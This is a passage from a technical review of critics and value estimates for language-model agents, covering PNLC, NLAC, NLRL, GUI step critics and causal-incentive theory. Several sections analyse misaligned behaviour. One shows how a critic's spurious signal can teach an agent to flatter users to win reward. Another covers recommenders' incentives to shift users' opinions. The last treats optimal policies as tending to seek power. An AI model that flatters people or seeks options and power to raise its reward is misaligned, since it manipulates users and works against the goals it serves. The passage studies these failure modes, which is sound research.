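The random choices show that extra proposals alone don't explain the gains. GPT-4.1 gained the fewest percentage points, but the critic removed 36% of its failures, compared with 28% for the smallest model. However, the critic appears to have been trained on repeated attempts at the same tasks. When Biré and colleagues trained a critic on three other travel sites and tested it on Google Flights, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 42.7%, compared with 48.3% with a critic trained on Google Flights itself and 26.2% without a critic. The error ranges are about 6 points, so most of the benefit seems to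 carry over to a similar site.

A critic carries over less well between policies. One trained on GPT-4.1's episodes raised the 7-billion-parameter model only to 43.1% and left the 72-billion-parameter model almost unchanged at 69.5%. One likely reason is that a weaker model may do poorly from a page where GPT-4.1 usually succeeds.

Biré and colleagues also examined a flight-booking task that the smaller agent always failed, using a successful GPT-4.1 episode as the standard. The correct action was missing from the three proposals in 50.3% of steps, so they conclude that the proposals are the main bottleneck. But in the remaining steps, the critic chose correctly only about 27% of the time (13.6 correct choices for every 36.2 errors). A random choice among three different actions would be right about 33% of the time. This is weak evidence about the critic's general accuracy, because the researchers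 selected the task because the agent failed it, and actions that differed from the GPT-4.1 episode might also have worked. The result does show that a critic can raise average success while giving no useful guidance on a particular task.

Increasing the number of proposals from three to eight didn't help either, with the 7-billion-parameter model reaching a success rate of 54.5%. The extra proposals were often fillers, such as refreshing the page, and the critic had less training on them. A large VLM could also choose among the proposals without any training. With GPT-4.1 as the selector, the same model reached 54.3%, within the error range of the learned critic, but this cost more.

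Several critics from 2026 judge only individual steps. The critic in *GAIA* (2026) estimates how likely each proposed action is to be correct and selects the one most likely to be correct. *VisCritic* (2026) compares the screens before and after an action. By default it does this after the action has been taken, and it can trigger a retry. To rank actions in advance, it needs a second model that predicts the next screen. A step can be correct by either standard and still belong to a plan that fails later, so these scores aren't values in the sense of expected future reward.

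*PRO-CUA* (2026) warns that when an agent executes the action its critic scores highest, the critic's errors directly affect what the agent does. It instead uses step scores to train the policy. Critic-free training from final outcomes remains common for GUI agents. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) lists several systems based on GRPO and notes that assigning credit to individual steps requires more resources as tasks get longer.

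## Critics that describe predicted outcomes in words

A score can help an agent choose among actions it has already proposed, but it doesn't indicate what a better action would be. In the flight-booking task that Biré and colleagues examined, the correct action was missing from the proposals about half the time. Some critics therefore describe predicted outcomes in words, such as a customer losing trust, and the agent uses these descriptions to revise its plan.

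### What a single number leaves out

If a shop values each sale at +1 and each complaint at −1, a pushy message that leads to a sale 80% of the time and a complaint 40% of the time has an expected value of 0.4. So does a cautious message that leads to a sale 50% of the time and a complaint 10% of the time. A critic that outputs one number therefore rates them equally, although the first needs to be less annoying and the second more persuasive.

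Successor features, an older idea in reinforcement learning, keep such predictions apart. If φ(s) is a list of numbers that describes a state, the successor features are the expected discounted sum of these lists from the present state s₀ onwards:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* that when the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ · w, the action value is Q = ψ · w. In the shop example, the features record sales and complaints, and the weights are +1 and −1. With γ = 1, ψ is (0.8, 0.4) for the pushy message and (0.5, 0.1) for the cautious one. If the shop later changes the weight on complaints to −2, the same predictions give new values of 0 and 0.3, without the retraining that an ordinary critic would need.

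Developers have to choose the features in advance, which is hard for open-ended conversations. A sentence can describe an outcome that nobody listed beforehand.

### Scoring named outcomes

*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) introduced Planning with a Natural Language Critic (PNLC). Before writing a message or command, the agent writes a short plan, called a thought. The critic learns a goal-conditioned value, Q(s, thought, g), which estimates how likely the agent is to reach outcome g if it follows that thought in state s. Because the critic scores the plan rather than the message, it doesn't have to learn about differences in wording.

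The critic learns from recorded episodes, which an ordinary prompted model can produce. A language model summarises each history, and GPT-3 converts the summaries and thoughts into embeddings. The critic is a small network that takes these embeddings as input and has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. Each training example consists of a state, a thought, the next state and a random later state from the same episode, which serves as g. Training uses the implicit Q-learning losses, with g as an extra input and a reward of 1 for reaching g.

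In PNLC, GPT-4 proposes a thought at run time, and a language model writes two good and two bad outcomes that might follow. The critic scores each outcome. GPT-4 then reads the outcomes and their scores and can revise the thought. PNLC never changes GPT-4's weights, so it also works with models available only through an API.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that asks for donations to Save the Children and plans to appeal to the charity's credibility. The critic predicts a 40% chance that the user feels reassured and responds positively, and a 30% chance that the user distrusts the agent because its answer is too vague. Because this prediction identifies vagueness as a possible problem, which a single estimate of success would not, the agent could keep the appeal and add specific facts.

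In a longer example, the donor has called donations a waste of money, and the agent plans to talk about the charity's accomplishments. The critic gives 0.11 to the donor becoming intrigued and 0.58 to the donor remaining unconvinced. The agent then decides to share financial accountability reports or third-party endorsements instead.

In both examples the language model describes the possible outcomes and the critic only scores them, so the critic never scores an outcome that the model didn't generate. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on a model's intuition in this way could be risky in specialised fields such as medical diagnosis.

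### Are the percentages probabilities?

Hong and colleagues describe Q as the likelihood of reaching the goal. The discount makes little difference to this interpretation because the persuasion conversations last at most ten turns. With γ = 0.99, an outcome certain to happen ten turns later has a value of about 0.9 instead of 1.

The expectile of 0.8 matters more. Suppose that recorded agents continue from some state in two equally common ways. One leads to a donation 80% of the time and a refusal 20% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Each outcome therefore happens half the time. But V for a donation is the 0.8-expectile of 0.8 and 0.2:

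0.8(0.8 − V) = 0.2(V − 0.2), so V = 0.68

The same calculation also gives a V of 0.68 for a refusal. The two values add up to 1.36, although only one of the outcomes can happen.

PNLC's values for bad outcomes tend to be too high for an agent that will try to avoid them, because the expectile gives more weight to continuations that make the named outcome more likely. The value for a donation is roughly the chance of a donation if the agent tries to get one, and the value for a refusal is roughly the chance of a refusal if the agent tries to be refused.

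The choice of training goals creates another problem. As the paper describes it, g always comes from later in the same episode, so the agent reached the goal in every training example. If the agent gets the reward on arrival, all the training targets in a ten-turn conversation should end up between 0.91 and 1. An estimate of 0.11 would have to come from incomplete training, the network's response to unfamiliar sentences, or a step the paper doesn't describe. Drawing some goals from other episodes would provide examples of failure, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

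It is also unclear when an outcome has been reached. Each goal in training summarizes one particular history, while "the donor remains unconvinced" fits many. To check the percentages, someone would need a rule for deciding whether a donor was reassured, and could then count how often the outcome followed predictions near 40%. Hong and colleagues report no such test, so there is no evidence that the donor would be reassured in 40 out of 100 such conversations.

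Training can aim at a probability more directly. The Brier score is the squared difference between a prediction and an outcome of 0 or 1, and on average it is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a PPO critic trained on the final outcome minimises this score. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses a scoring rule of this kind to train the confidence an agent states at each step. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) distinguishes task success from the discounted return that critics usually estimate. All three papers deal with overall success, which is easier to check than an outcome described in words, such as growing distrust.

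### What improved PNLC's plans

Hong and colleagues tested PNLC on WebShop, on a persuasion task and on Avalon, a game in which three good players try to complete missions despite two evil ones. In Avalon, the agent plays Merlin, who knows which players are evil but loses if they identify him. In the persuasion task, GPT-3.5 plays a sceptical donor who can give at most $2. GPT-3.5 also produced the training conversations, which raised only $0.21 on average.

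These are the averages over 100 test runs:

| Method | WebShop success | Avalon wins | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without a critic | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| PNLC with one success estimate instead of outcomes | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| PNLC with a choice among five thoughts instead of revision | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |
| General tree search (LATS, 30 simulations) | 44% | 38% | $0.78 |
| Search designed for the task (30 simulations) | 48% | 42% | $0.74 |
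| PNLC | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

PNLC's lead over GPT-4 without a critic is too large to be luck. Its five-point lead over the specialised search in Avalon could be luck, because a win rate based on 100 games has a standard error of about five points. PNLC tied with Agent Q on WebShop, though Agent Q used a much smaller model than GPT-4. PNLC was faster there, taking about 5 seconds per decision compared with 46 for Agent Q.

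The second row shows that a bare success estimate didn't help GPT-4. But this ablation removes both the descriptions of outcomes and the number attached to each. A better test of the critic, which Hong and colleagues didn't run, would keep the descriptions and replace its numbers with random ones or with GPT-4's own guesses.

In the example with the sceptical donor, the sentence saying he remained unconvinced might have changed the plan regardless of the number that came with it. The revision prompt also includes an instruction to diagnose a possible reason for failure if GPT-4 predicts that the plan won't work. The results are therefore good evidence that it helps to show a model specific outcomes and let it revise, but not that the learned numbers are accurate or useful.

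### Summarising many rollouts

PNLC adds words to a numerical critic. In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Feng, Liu and colleagues instead make the value itself a text that describes how good a state is and why. They consider ordinary policy-gradient training passive because it can reinforce a good action only after the agent happens to try it. An explanation of why an action fails could lead the agent to a better one sooner.

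NLRL has verbal versions of Monte Carlo and temporal-difference (TD) value estimation. In language Monte Carlo, a language model reads several complete episodes that start from the same state and summarises them. In language TD, the agent looks only a few steps ahead, and the critic writes an evaluation of each state the agent reaches. One prompt combines each short path with the evaluation at its end, which corresponds to adding the reward and the next value. Another merges the results for all the paths, which corresponds to averaging. NLRL can use these texts directly or fine-tune a smaller model to write them.

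Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on two mazes, where a reward closer to zero is better. When the model wrote its evaluations directly, without looking ahead, the average reward rose from −27.3 to −18.3 in one maze but fell from −27.1 to −33.6 in the other. Language TD, which looked ahead along eight paths of three steps each, reached −11.2 and −12.2. Its evaluations were still unreliable in places. For example, one put the goal within two more steps of the agent when it was at least four steps away.

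A model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the board game Breakthrough, identified the side with the advantage more than 85% of the time when its evaluations were compared with the results of simulated games. The best model without this training managed 61%, and guessing would give 50%. This tests a verbal critic against outcomes, but only coarsely, because a critic could identify the stronger side every time and still give wrong reasons or confuse a 60% chance of winning with a 90% chance.

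The main drawback is the number of rollouts. A single language Monte Carlo estimate requires several complete episodes from one state, all of which must fit in the model's input. This is feasible in tic-tac-toe but takes a lot of compute in a long conversation with a customer.

### Learning to write predictions from single turns

Natural Language Actor-Critic (NLAC) avoids this drawback by learning from one recorded turn at a time. Joey Hong and Sergey Levine, who also worked on PNLC, introduced it with three colleagues in December 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. NLAC uses one language model for every job, with a different prompt for each.

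The central part is the language successor model, M. It reads a history and an action and writes a short description of what will happen next, up to whether the task succeeds. Its training method, the language Bellman backup, works as follows:

1. Take a recorded turn with history s, action a, reward r and next history s′, which includes the customer's reply.
2. Have a slowly updated copy of the model read s′ and write one possible continuation, d′.
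3. Prompt the copy to combine the actual reply with d′ into one description, with more emphasis on the reply.
4. Train M to write this description from s and a alone, without seeing the reply.

The actual reply and the predicted continuation correspond to the reward and the next state's value in ordinary TD learning. The extra emphasis on the reply takes the place of a discount factor.

Suppose an agent changes a customer's order, and the customer then asks for a second change. From that point, the copy predicts that the shop's system will reject the second change. The combined description contains the successful first change, the new request and the predicted rejection. M learns to predict all three from the state before the first change.

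An evaluator then reads several descriptions sampled from M and writes a critique of the action. In one of the paper's examples, a customer named Sofia Thomas wants a couple of exchanges, and the agent is about to submit the first one. The evaluator writes that the action is not optimal and that a later exchange will fail because the shop allows only one modification. In response, the model revises the action and asks whether she wants to change anything else.

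Finally, NLAC trains the policy on the revised action a_r by minimising

−log π(a_r | s)

The policy thus learns to ask the question immediately, without a critique. This process, which Hong and colleagues call distillation, can teach the policy actions it would rarely have sampled.

In every experiment, the evaluator used only one description (k = 1), and a single prompt produced both the prediction and the critique. If an action leads to failure 30% of the time, a perfectly trained M predicts failure in 30% of its samples. An evaluator with ten samples could estimate this risk, but a critique based on one sample treats the action as if it always failed or always succeeded. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that environments with more randomness may need a higher k.

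Reasoning models need a further step because the model writes its training target after seeing the customer's reply, and its written reasoning refers to that reply. Another prompt is used to rewrite this reasoning so that it looks like a prediction. M therefore trains on reasoning that appears to predict a reply the model had already seen.

### What the theorem proves

The NLAC paper includes a theorem that the trained critic preserves the order of the true action values. There is a function g, which never reverses the order of two critiques, such that

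Q(s, a) = g(critique of a in s)

The proof concerns the model's internal representation of a state and action, Φ(s, a), rather than the text. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of state features, as in the shop example. It also assumes that the language Bellman backup changes the representation in exactly this way:

Φ(s, a) ← φ(s) + γ · E[Φ(s′, a′)]

This is the standard update for learning successor features. Each repetition multiplies the error by at most γ, so Φ converges to the successor features. Multiplying them by the reward weights gives Q.

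The theorem depends most on the second assumption. The prompt asks a language model to combine two descriptions, and nothing guarantees that this adds up the internal representations with the right discount. Hong and colleagues concede that the assumptions are difficult to ensure in practice. The theorem also requires that critiques can be ranked, for instance by how positive they sound, and it assumes rather than proves that this ranking agrees with the true values.

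A second theorem states that repeated training leads to the best possible policy. It assumes an oracle that always revises an action into one at least as good, which the paper calls a strong assumption. This assumption is still not quite enough, because an oracle that returned every action unchanged would meet it and the policy would never improve.

The theorems therefore explain why predicting the future in words could lead to correct rankings, but they don't show that NLAC's critic ranks actions correctly. They also don't address whether the events it describes will happen.

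### Did the words improve the policy, or only the ranking?

Hong and colleagues trained two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and QwQ (32 billion). The tasks were competition mathematics, Twenty Questions with hidden objects that the agent hadn't trained on, and customer service from τ-bench. GPT-5 played the customers and answered the agent's questions in Twenty Questions.

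Some of the comparison methods change one part of NLAC. Self-Distill revises actions after reading four complete rollouts instead of a critique. The NLRL version summarises four rollouts and picks the best of several actions. NLQL learns the same kind of verbal critic as NLAC, but only uses the critiques to pick the best of several sampled actions. These are the success rates:

| Method | Twenty Questions, 7B | Retail, 7B | Twenty Questions, 32B | Retail, 32B |
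|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.2% | 31% | 24.0% | 52% |
| GRPO | 18.4% | 32% | 25.6% | 49% |
| Self-Distill | 10.4% | 24% | 26.8% | 35% |
| NLRL | 25.8% | 25% | 31.8% | 44% |
| NLQL | 24.2% | 29% | 31.4% | 51% |
| NLAC | 26.0% | 42% | 32.1% | 56% |

The paper claims a 30% improvement over standard reinforcement learning on Twenty Questions and the retail tasks. The smaller model's retail result roughly matches that claim, but the larger model beat PPO there by only four percentage points, a relative improvement of 8%. On airline tasks, which were not used in training, the larger model reached 43% with NLAC and 41% with PPO. NLAC had no advantage in mathematics, where the agent acts only once and the critic has no later events to predict.

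The comparison with NLQL comes closest to separating the effect of the verbal critique from the effect of ranking. On Twenty Questions, ranking alone did nearly as well as revision. In retail, revision added 13 points for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one. This difference makes sense if the model can already think of good questions in Twenty Questions but needs a critique to notice that it should check for further requests before changing a retail order.

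However, revision also gives the model a second attempt, which might help even with a poor critique. The paper doesn't test revision with an untrained critic, so it is unclear how much of the 13 points comes from learning to predict outcomes. The clearest evidence that training the critic helps is NLQL's lead over NLRL on customer service, since both select from sampled actions. But the NLRL version in that comparison didn't train its critic, whereas Feng and colleagues' full method can fine-tune it.

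NLAC can also reuse old episodes. A version that took half of each training batch from a replay buffer did about as well as the main one (39% and 58% on retail). During training, the model gradually lost its ability to follow the prompts for combining predictions and revising actions. The score eventually collapsed to zero in every run, so the researchers stopped training before this became noticeable. Penalties for departing from the original model prevented the collapse but did not significantly improve the final results.

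### How well the critiques predict success

Hong and colleagues tested whether NLAC's critiques contain information about the final reward. They had a separate language model read each critique and estimate the probability of success, then compared these estimates with the returns in 100 held-out episodes. They scored the estimates by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Because luck affects the outcome, even an ideal critic would usually score below 1.

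| Critic | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained verbal critic | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| NLAC | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Numerical critic with Monte Carlo regression | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Training nearly doubled the critic's explained variance, even on airline tasks absent from its training data. The numerical critic still predicted success better, as expected, because its training directly minimised this kind of error. The separate model may also have lost some information when it turned each critique into a number.

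This test measures only overall success. If a critique predicts that Sofia Thomas will ask for a second exchange and the task then fails for another reason, the critique still counts as a good prediction. Neither the PNLC paper nor the NLAC paper checks how often the specific predicted events happen.

A verbal critic is easier to check if it finishes with a number. The critic in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reasons in words before it gives a value, so researchers can compare that value with returns without using a second model to interpret the text.

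A more accurate critic may not give more useful advice, because an agent can receive a correct warning and still not know what to do about it. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* argues that feedback should improve the policy that reads it, not just be correct. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) measures and corrects its critic's calibration, and one of its interventions warns the agent when the predicted chance of failure exceeds 60%. It concludes that interventions based on accurate predictions do not necessarily prevent failures.

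## What a value estimate says about an intermediate state

Most of the critics described so far train on episodes that give no reward until the last turn, yet they output a number for every earlier turn. That number can only be an estimate of the state's instrumental value, which is its worth as a means to later reward, as opposed to any reward the agent receives in the state itself.

If an episode pays a reward r at its last step T and nothing earlier, the exact value of the state at step t is

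V(sₜ) = E[γᵀ⁻ᵗ · r | sₜ]

This expression has no term for reward at any step before T. The exact value of every earlier state is therefore entirely instrumental.

### A question that pays nothing

Suppose a support agent receives a vague complaint. It can answer immediately, which solves the problem with probability 0.4, or ask a clarifying question, which the user answers with probability 0.8. If the user replies, the agent solves the problem with probability 0.9. If the user leaves, the episode fails. Success gives a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.95 per turn, and the agent's policy is to ask half the time.

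| State or action | Value |
|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.684 |
| Start state | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.684 = 0.542 |
| After the user's reply | 0.9 |
| After the user leaves | 0 |

The informed state has a value of 0.9, even though reaching it gives no reward. The advantage is +0.142 for asking and −0.142 for answering. Asking is better as long as the user replies more than 47% of the time.

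A state can have a high value even if the agent has done nothing useful. If a user opens with a clear complaint, for example, the start state may already have a value of 0.9. The advantage, or the change in value over a turn, shows what that turn contributed.

Intermediate rewards make the value harder to interpret. If the developer adds a reward of 0.1 for every question, asking is worth 0.784, and 0.1 of that is the reward for the question itself. The bonus also distorts the agent's choice of what to do next. If users never left, an endless series of questions would be worth 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, which is more than solving the problem is worth. The chatbot that Jaques and colleagues rewarded for asking questions had a similar incentive, and it then asked nothing else.

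### A state that the policy can't use

The informed state has a value of 0.9 only under a policy that uses the reply. A policy that gives everyone the same generic answer succeeds 40% of the time after a reply, so the informed state's value under that policy is 0.4. Asking then has a value of 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.304, which is less than the value of answering immediately.

If an agent can't yet use the replies to its questions, a critic trained on its episodes correctly assigns a low value to asking. But training on that critic's advantages makes the agent ask less often, so it gets fewer chances to learn how to use the replies. A low value can therefore reflect what the policy can't yet do, even if the state would be very useful to a better policy. This is why it matters whether a critic estimates the value of the behaviour policy, the current policy or the best policy that the data support.

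### Chance, delay and size of reward

The value of asking, 0.684, combines a 72% chance of success with a delay of one turn. A 68.4% chance of immediate success has the same value, and so does a guaranteed partial reward of 0.72 one turn later. In WebShop, a product page with a value of 0.75 might offer either a sure purchase that meets three of the four requirements or a 75% chance of one that meets all four.

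These possibilities call for different actions. A shopper who is sure to get the wrong sole should look at other shoes, while one who may get the perfect pair should check the details on the page. An exact value avoids this ambiguity when γ is 1 and the only reward is a final 1 or 0, but it still doesn't show what might cause a failure.

### Signs of success and causes of success

Some states have a high value because they make success more likely. Others are just common in episodes that were going to succeed anyway.

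Suppose half of all users have easy problems, which the agent solves 90% of the time, and half have hard problems, which it solves 30% of the time. In the recorded conversations, only the users with easy problems say thanks early on. A critic that outputs 0.9 after a thank-you and 0.3 otherwise predicts the outcomes of these conversations as well as possible.

Now the agent starts to flatter people, and everyone says thanks. Their problems are as hard as before, so the true value is 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. The critic still outputs 0.9. Flattery appears to raise the expected reward by 0.3 when it adds nothing, and a policy trained on these values will learn to flatter.

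Flattery could even do harm. An unprompted thank-you indicates which kind of problem the user has, and the agent could use that information to decide how much care to take, but it loses the information if flattery leads every user to say thanks. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws a related distinction with a fitness tracker, where an agent may have an incentive to influence the step count for the information it provides, but to influence physical activity for direct control.

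Using the full history as the state removes the error in principle. A thank-you that follows flattery and an unprompted one are then different states, with exact values of 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. Whether a trained critic learns the difference depends on its input and training data.

The input has to contain the flattering message. DigiRL's two most recent screenshots, for example, might show the reply without the message that prompted it. The data also have to include enough flattered users and how their conversations ended. If the agent flattered one user in 20 and the critic ignores the flattery, it learns a value of about 0.87 for a thank-you, which is hardly better than 0.9.

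Episodes from the agent's own policy eventually provide the missing examples. If the agent comes to flatter everyone, a thank-you is followed by success only 60% of the time, and the critic's estimate falls to 0.6. By then the agent already flatters routinely, and training doesn't discourage the flattery because its advantage is zero.

Human staff may also act on things that the transcript leaves out. Suppose they flatter only callers who sound relaxed, and these callers all have easy problems. Conversations with flattery then succeed 90% of the time, and even the full transcript doesn't show why. Giving the critic the full history removes this kind of error only if whoever chose the recorded actions used only that history. A language model that wrote its messages from the transcript alone meets this condition.

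### When the valued state is someone's attitude

In a persuasion task, a state's value depends largely on what the other person is thinking. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) introduces GDP-Zero, a system that tries to estimate this directly. Its task is to persuade people to donate to Save the Children. It needs no training because ChatGPT (the April 2023 version of GPT-3.5) serves as every component, including the value function.

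GDP-Zero values a conversation by adding a line in which the persuader asks whether the user would be interested in donating. ChatGPT then generates ten replies as the user. A donation scores 1, a positive reaction 0.5, a neutral one 0, a negative one −0.5 and a refusal −1. The value is the average of the ten scores. For example, three donations, four positive reactions, two neutral ones and one refusal give a value of 0.4.

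The score is an average over simulated replies, not a probability, although Yu and colleagues describe the value of a state as the probability that the conversation can lead to success. Ten neutral replies average 0, and so do five donations and five refusals. The score measures how the simulated user would respond if the agent asked for money now. A message that builds trust for a request three turns later therefore raises the score only if the trust already shows in the simulated replies, or if the system looks further ahead.

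GDP-Zero looks ahead by tree search. Each simulation tries a sequence of dialogue moves, such as proposing a donation, and ChatGPT writes both sides of the conversation. The score at the end of the sequence updates the estimates for all the moves that led to it. A single odd reply could distort everything simulated after it, so the search stores sequences of moves rather than one fixed wording of each turn, and generates several versions of the conversation. With ten simulations per turn, the system took about 35 seconds to respond.

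Forty participants rated GDP-Zero and 35 rated ChatGPT without the search. On a five-point scale for whether the chatbot had increased their intention to donate, GDP-Zero scored 4.30 and ChatGPT 3.77. The average probability of a donation was 0.79 for GDP-Zero and 0.73 for ChatGPT, but with standard deviations of almost 0.4, this difference could easily be due to chance. The search therefore had a clearer effect on the attitude the value function is meant to measure than on donations, which are why that attitude matters.

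Participants also rated GDP-Zero as less manipulative than ChatGPT (2.29 against 2.96), so a system can use someone's willingness to give to guide a conversation without appearing manipulative to them. But the method doesn't depend on the cause being good, and Yu and colleagues warn that people could use it for scams.

PNLC's critic scores reactions such as a donor feeling reassured. A critic that outputs only one number can assign the same value to a donor's trust if trust leads to donations in its training data, even though nobody designed it to detect trust.

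### Which variables an agent has a reason to control

Causal models can distinguish a donor's trust, which can cause a donation, from a thank-you that merely accompanies success. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. One variable is the agent's decision, and at least one other is its utility, which serves as the reward.

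One example is a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and both influence the clicks. A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it freely. Even the user's earlier opinions can have value of control, although the agent can't change them. Similarly, a support agent would benefit from having only easy users, but it can't choose them.

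An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent's decision can influence the variable. There is such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the utility and X_d is the value X would take under decision d. Everything else in the environment follows the agent's actual decision.

In the clarifying-question example, the optimal policy asks and then uses the reply. Let X be the information in the reply, and let d be answering immediately, which gives the agent no information. If the agent asked, with the same delay and the same risk that the user leaves, but X were what it would be under d, the expected return would fall from 0.684 to 0.304. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on X.

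Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to the utility. For the recommender, this path runs through the user's opinions, so it may benefit from showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make clicks more predictable. They suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would no longer increase its reward.

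In the flattery example, the diagram has an arrow from flattery to the thank-you but none from the thank-you to success. Under this diagram, the agent has no incentive to produce thanks, however often thanks and success occur together. If the agent's later messages depend on whether the user said thanks, the thank-you affects success through those messages, so an incentive becomes possible.

This test requires knowing the causal diagram, which a transcript doesn't provide. The analysis also covers a single decision, so it treats the agent's later choices either as part of the environment or as part of one choice of a whole policy. The path criterion shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

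### Which outcomes an agent intends

An incentive is a property of the task, so it doesn't establish why a particular agent acted as it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome of its action if some alternative action would be at least as good for it, were that alternative guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he intends to get the payment, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the payment were guaranteed anyway. He doesn't intend the damage to the car, since he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed regardless.

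In symbols, with π for the agent's policy and π̂ for the alternative, the condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcomes fixed as π would have made them]

The fixed set of outcomes must also be as small as possible, which keeps side effects out.

By this test, the support agent intends to get information when it asks the clarifying question. Suppose it answered immediately but still had the information in the 80% of cases in which the user would have replied. Its expected return would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, compared with 0.684 for asking. The agent doesn't intend the extra turn of delay, because if it answered without the information and the delay still occurred, its expected return would be only 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, which is less than the return from asking.

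The delay has an instrumental control incentive, since asking without delay would be worth 0.72 instead of 0.684. Everitt and colleagues' definition counts any effect on utility, good or bad, while Ward and colleagues' definition requires the outcome to be a reason for the choice. Both definitions use the same path criterion, so you can't tell a means from a drawback using a diagram without numbers.

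Intention also differs from value because it excludes outcomes that are good only by luck. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which gives it a lot of watch time. A critic should give that state a very high value, but the recommender doesn't intend it, because the users would have fallen asleep whatever it recommended.

Ward and colleagues' definition depends on what the agent believes, which outsiders can't easily observe. Their behavioural version depends instead on whether the agent acts differently when someone guarantees the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent remains optimal under every such guarantee and switches policy only for a strictly higher utility.

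In the behavioural test, GPT-4 was instructed to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying when the user had already said the word, and continued when the user said "apple" instead. In a variation, the prompt explained that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and then towards "banana", as an agent with an instrumental goal should. But the prompt had told GPT-4 about this intermediate step, so the demonstration doesn't show that it would discover useful intermediate states by itself.

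In another demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named them, or that naming them may have made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

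### Power as value for many goals

Money and a working internet connection are useful for almost anything, and a single goal doesn't bring this out. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure such general usefulness by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V* is the value of state s under the best policy for the reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s now, so only the state's instrumental value remains. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

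Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can go from a state to either of two others and stay there permanently, the starting state has a POWER of 2/3, the expected maximum of two random rewards. With three states to choose from, the POWER is 3/4.

A state's POWER can differ sharply from its value for any one goal. A placed order is the best possible state for an agent that wants to buy exactly that product, but the state has little POWER if the agent can't cancel the order.

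Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. However, moving to the state with higher POWER is not always the best choice. In one counterexample, the agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. The lower-POWER move is optimal for two thirds of the random reward functions, because the other route is a detour for those goals.

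The formula also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but people have little power to win because they don't know which policy that is. They compare a state with two easily reached endings to a state with three endings, two of which each require one specific action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. An optimal agent has more POWER in the second state. An agent that can't find the rare actions can reach only one ending from there, so its POWER is 1/2, compared with 2/3 in the first state. They therefore offer a second definition, based on the best policy the agent knows for each goal.

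### What a critic could supply

An ordinary critic provides one term of the average in POWER, the value for a single reward function, and usually under a policy that isn't optimal. It gives no information about the other terms. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) does state a theorem that different reward functions always have different optimal value functions. If the reward depends only on the state, one can see why from the Bellman equation:

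R(s) = V*(s) − γ · max E[V*(s′)]

Anyone who knows V* in every state and where each action leads can calculate the reward. But a dialogue agent's critic only approximates the values of an imperfect policy, and nobody has an exact model of how customers reply.

A goal-conditioned critic comes closer to POWER because it takes the goal as an input. Suppose a critic estimates how likely a shop agent is to reach each of three outcomes if it tries to, before and after it processes an exchange that rules out any further change:

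| Outcome the agent tries to reach | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Item returned | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item exchanged | 0.8 | 1 |
| Order left unchanged | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.33 |

For an agent whose goal is the exchange, processing it raises the value from 0.8 to 1. But the average falls from 0.87 to 0.33 because the agent has given up most of its options.

The values before the exchange add up to 2.6, although only one of the outcomes can happen. A similar excess made PNLC's scores misleading as forecasts, but the excess suits a measure of power, since POWER depends on what the agent could achieve if it pursued each goal. An expectile close to 1 also fits Turner and colleagues' second definition fairly well, provided that the best recorded behaviour is about the best the agent knows.

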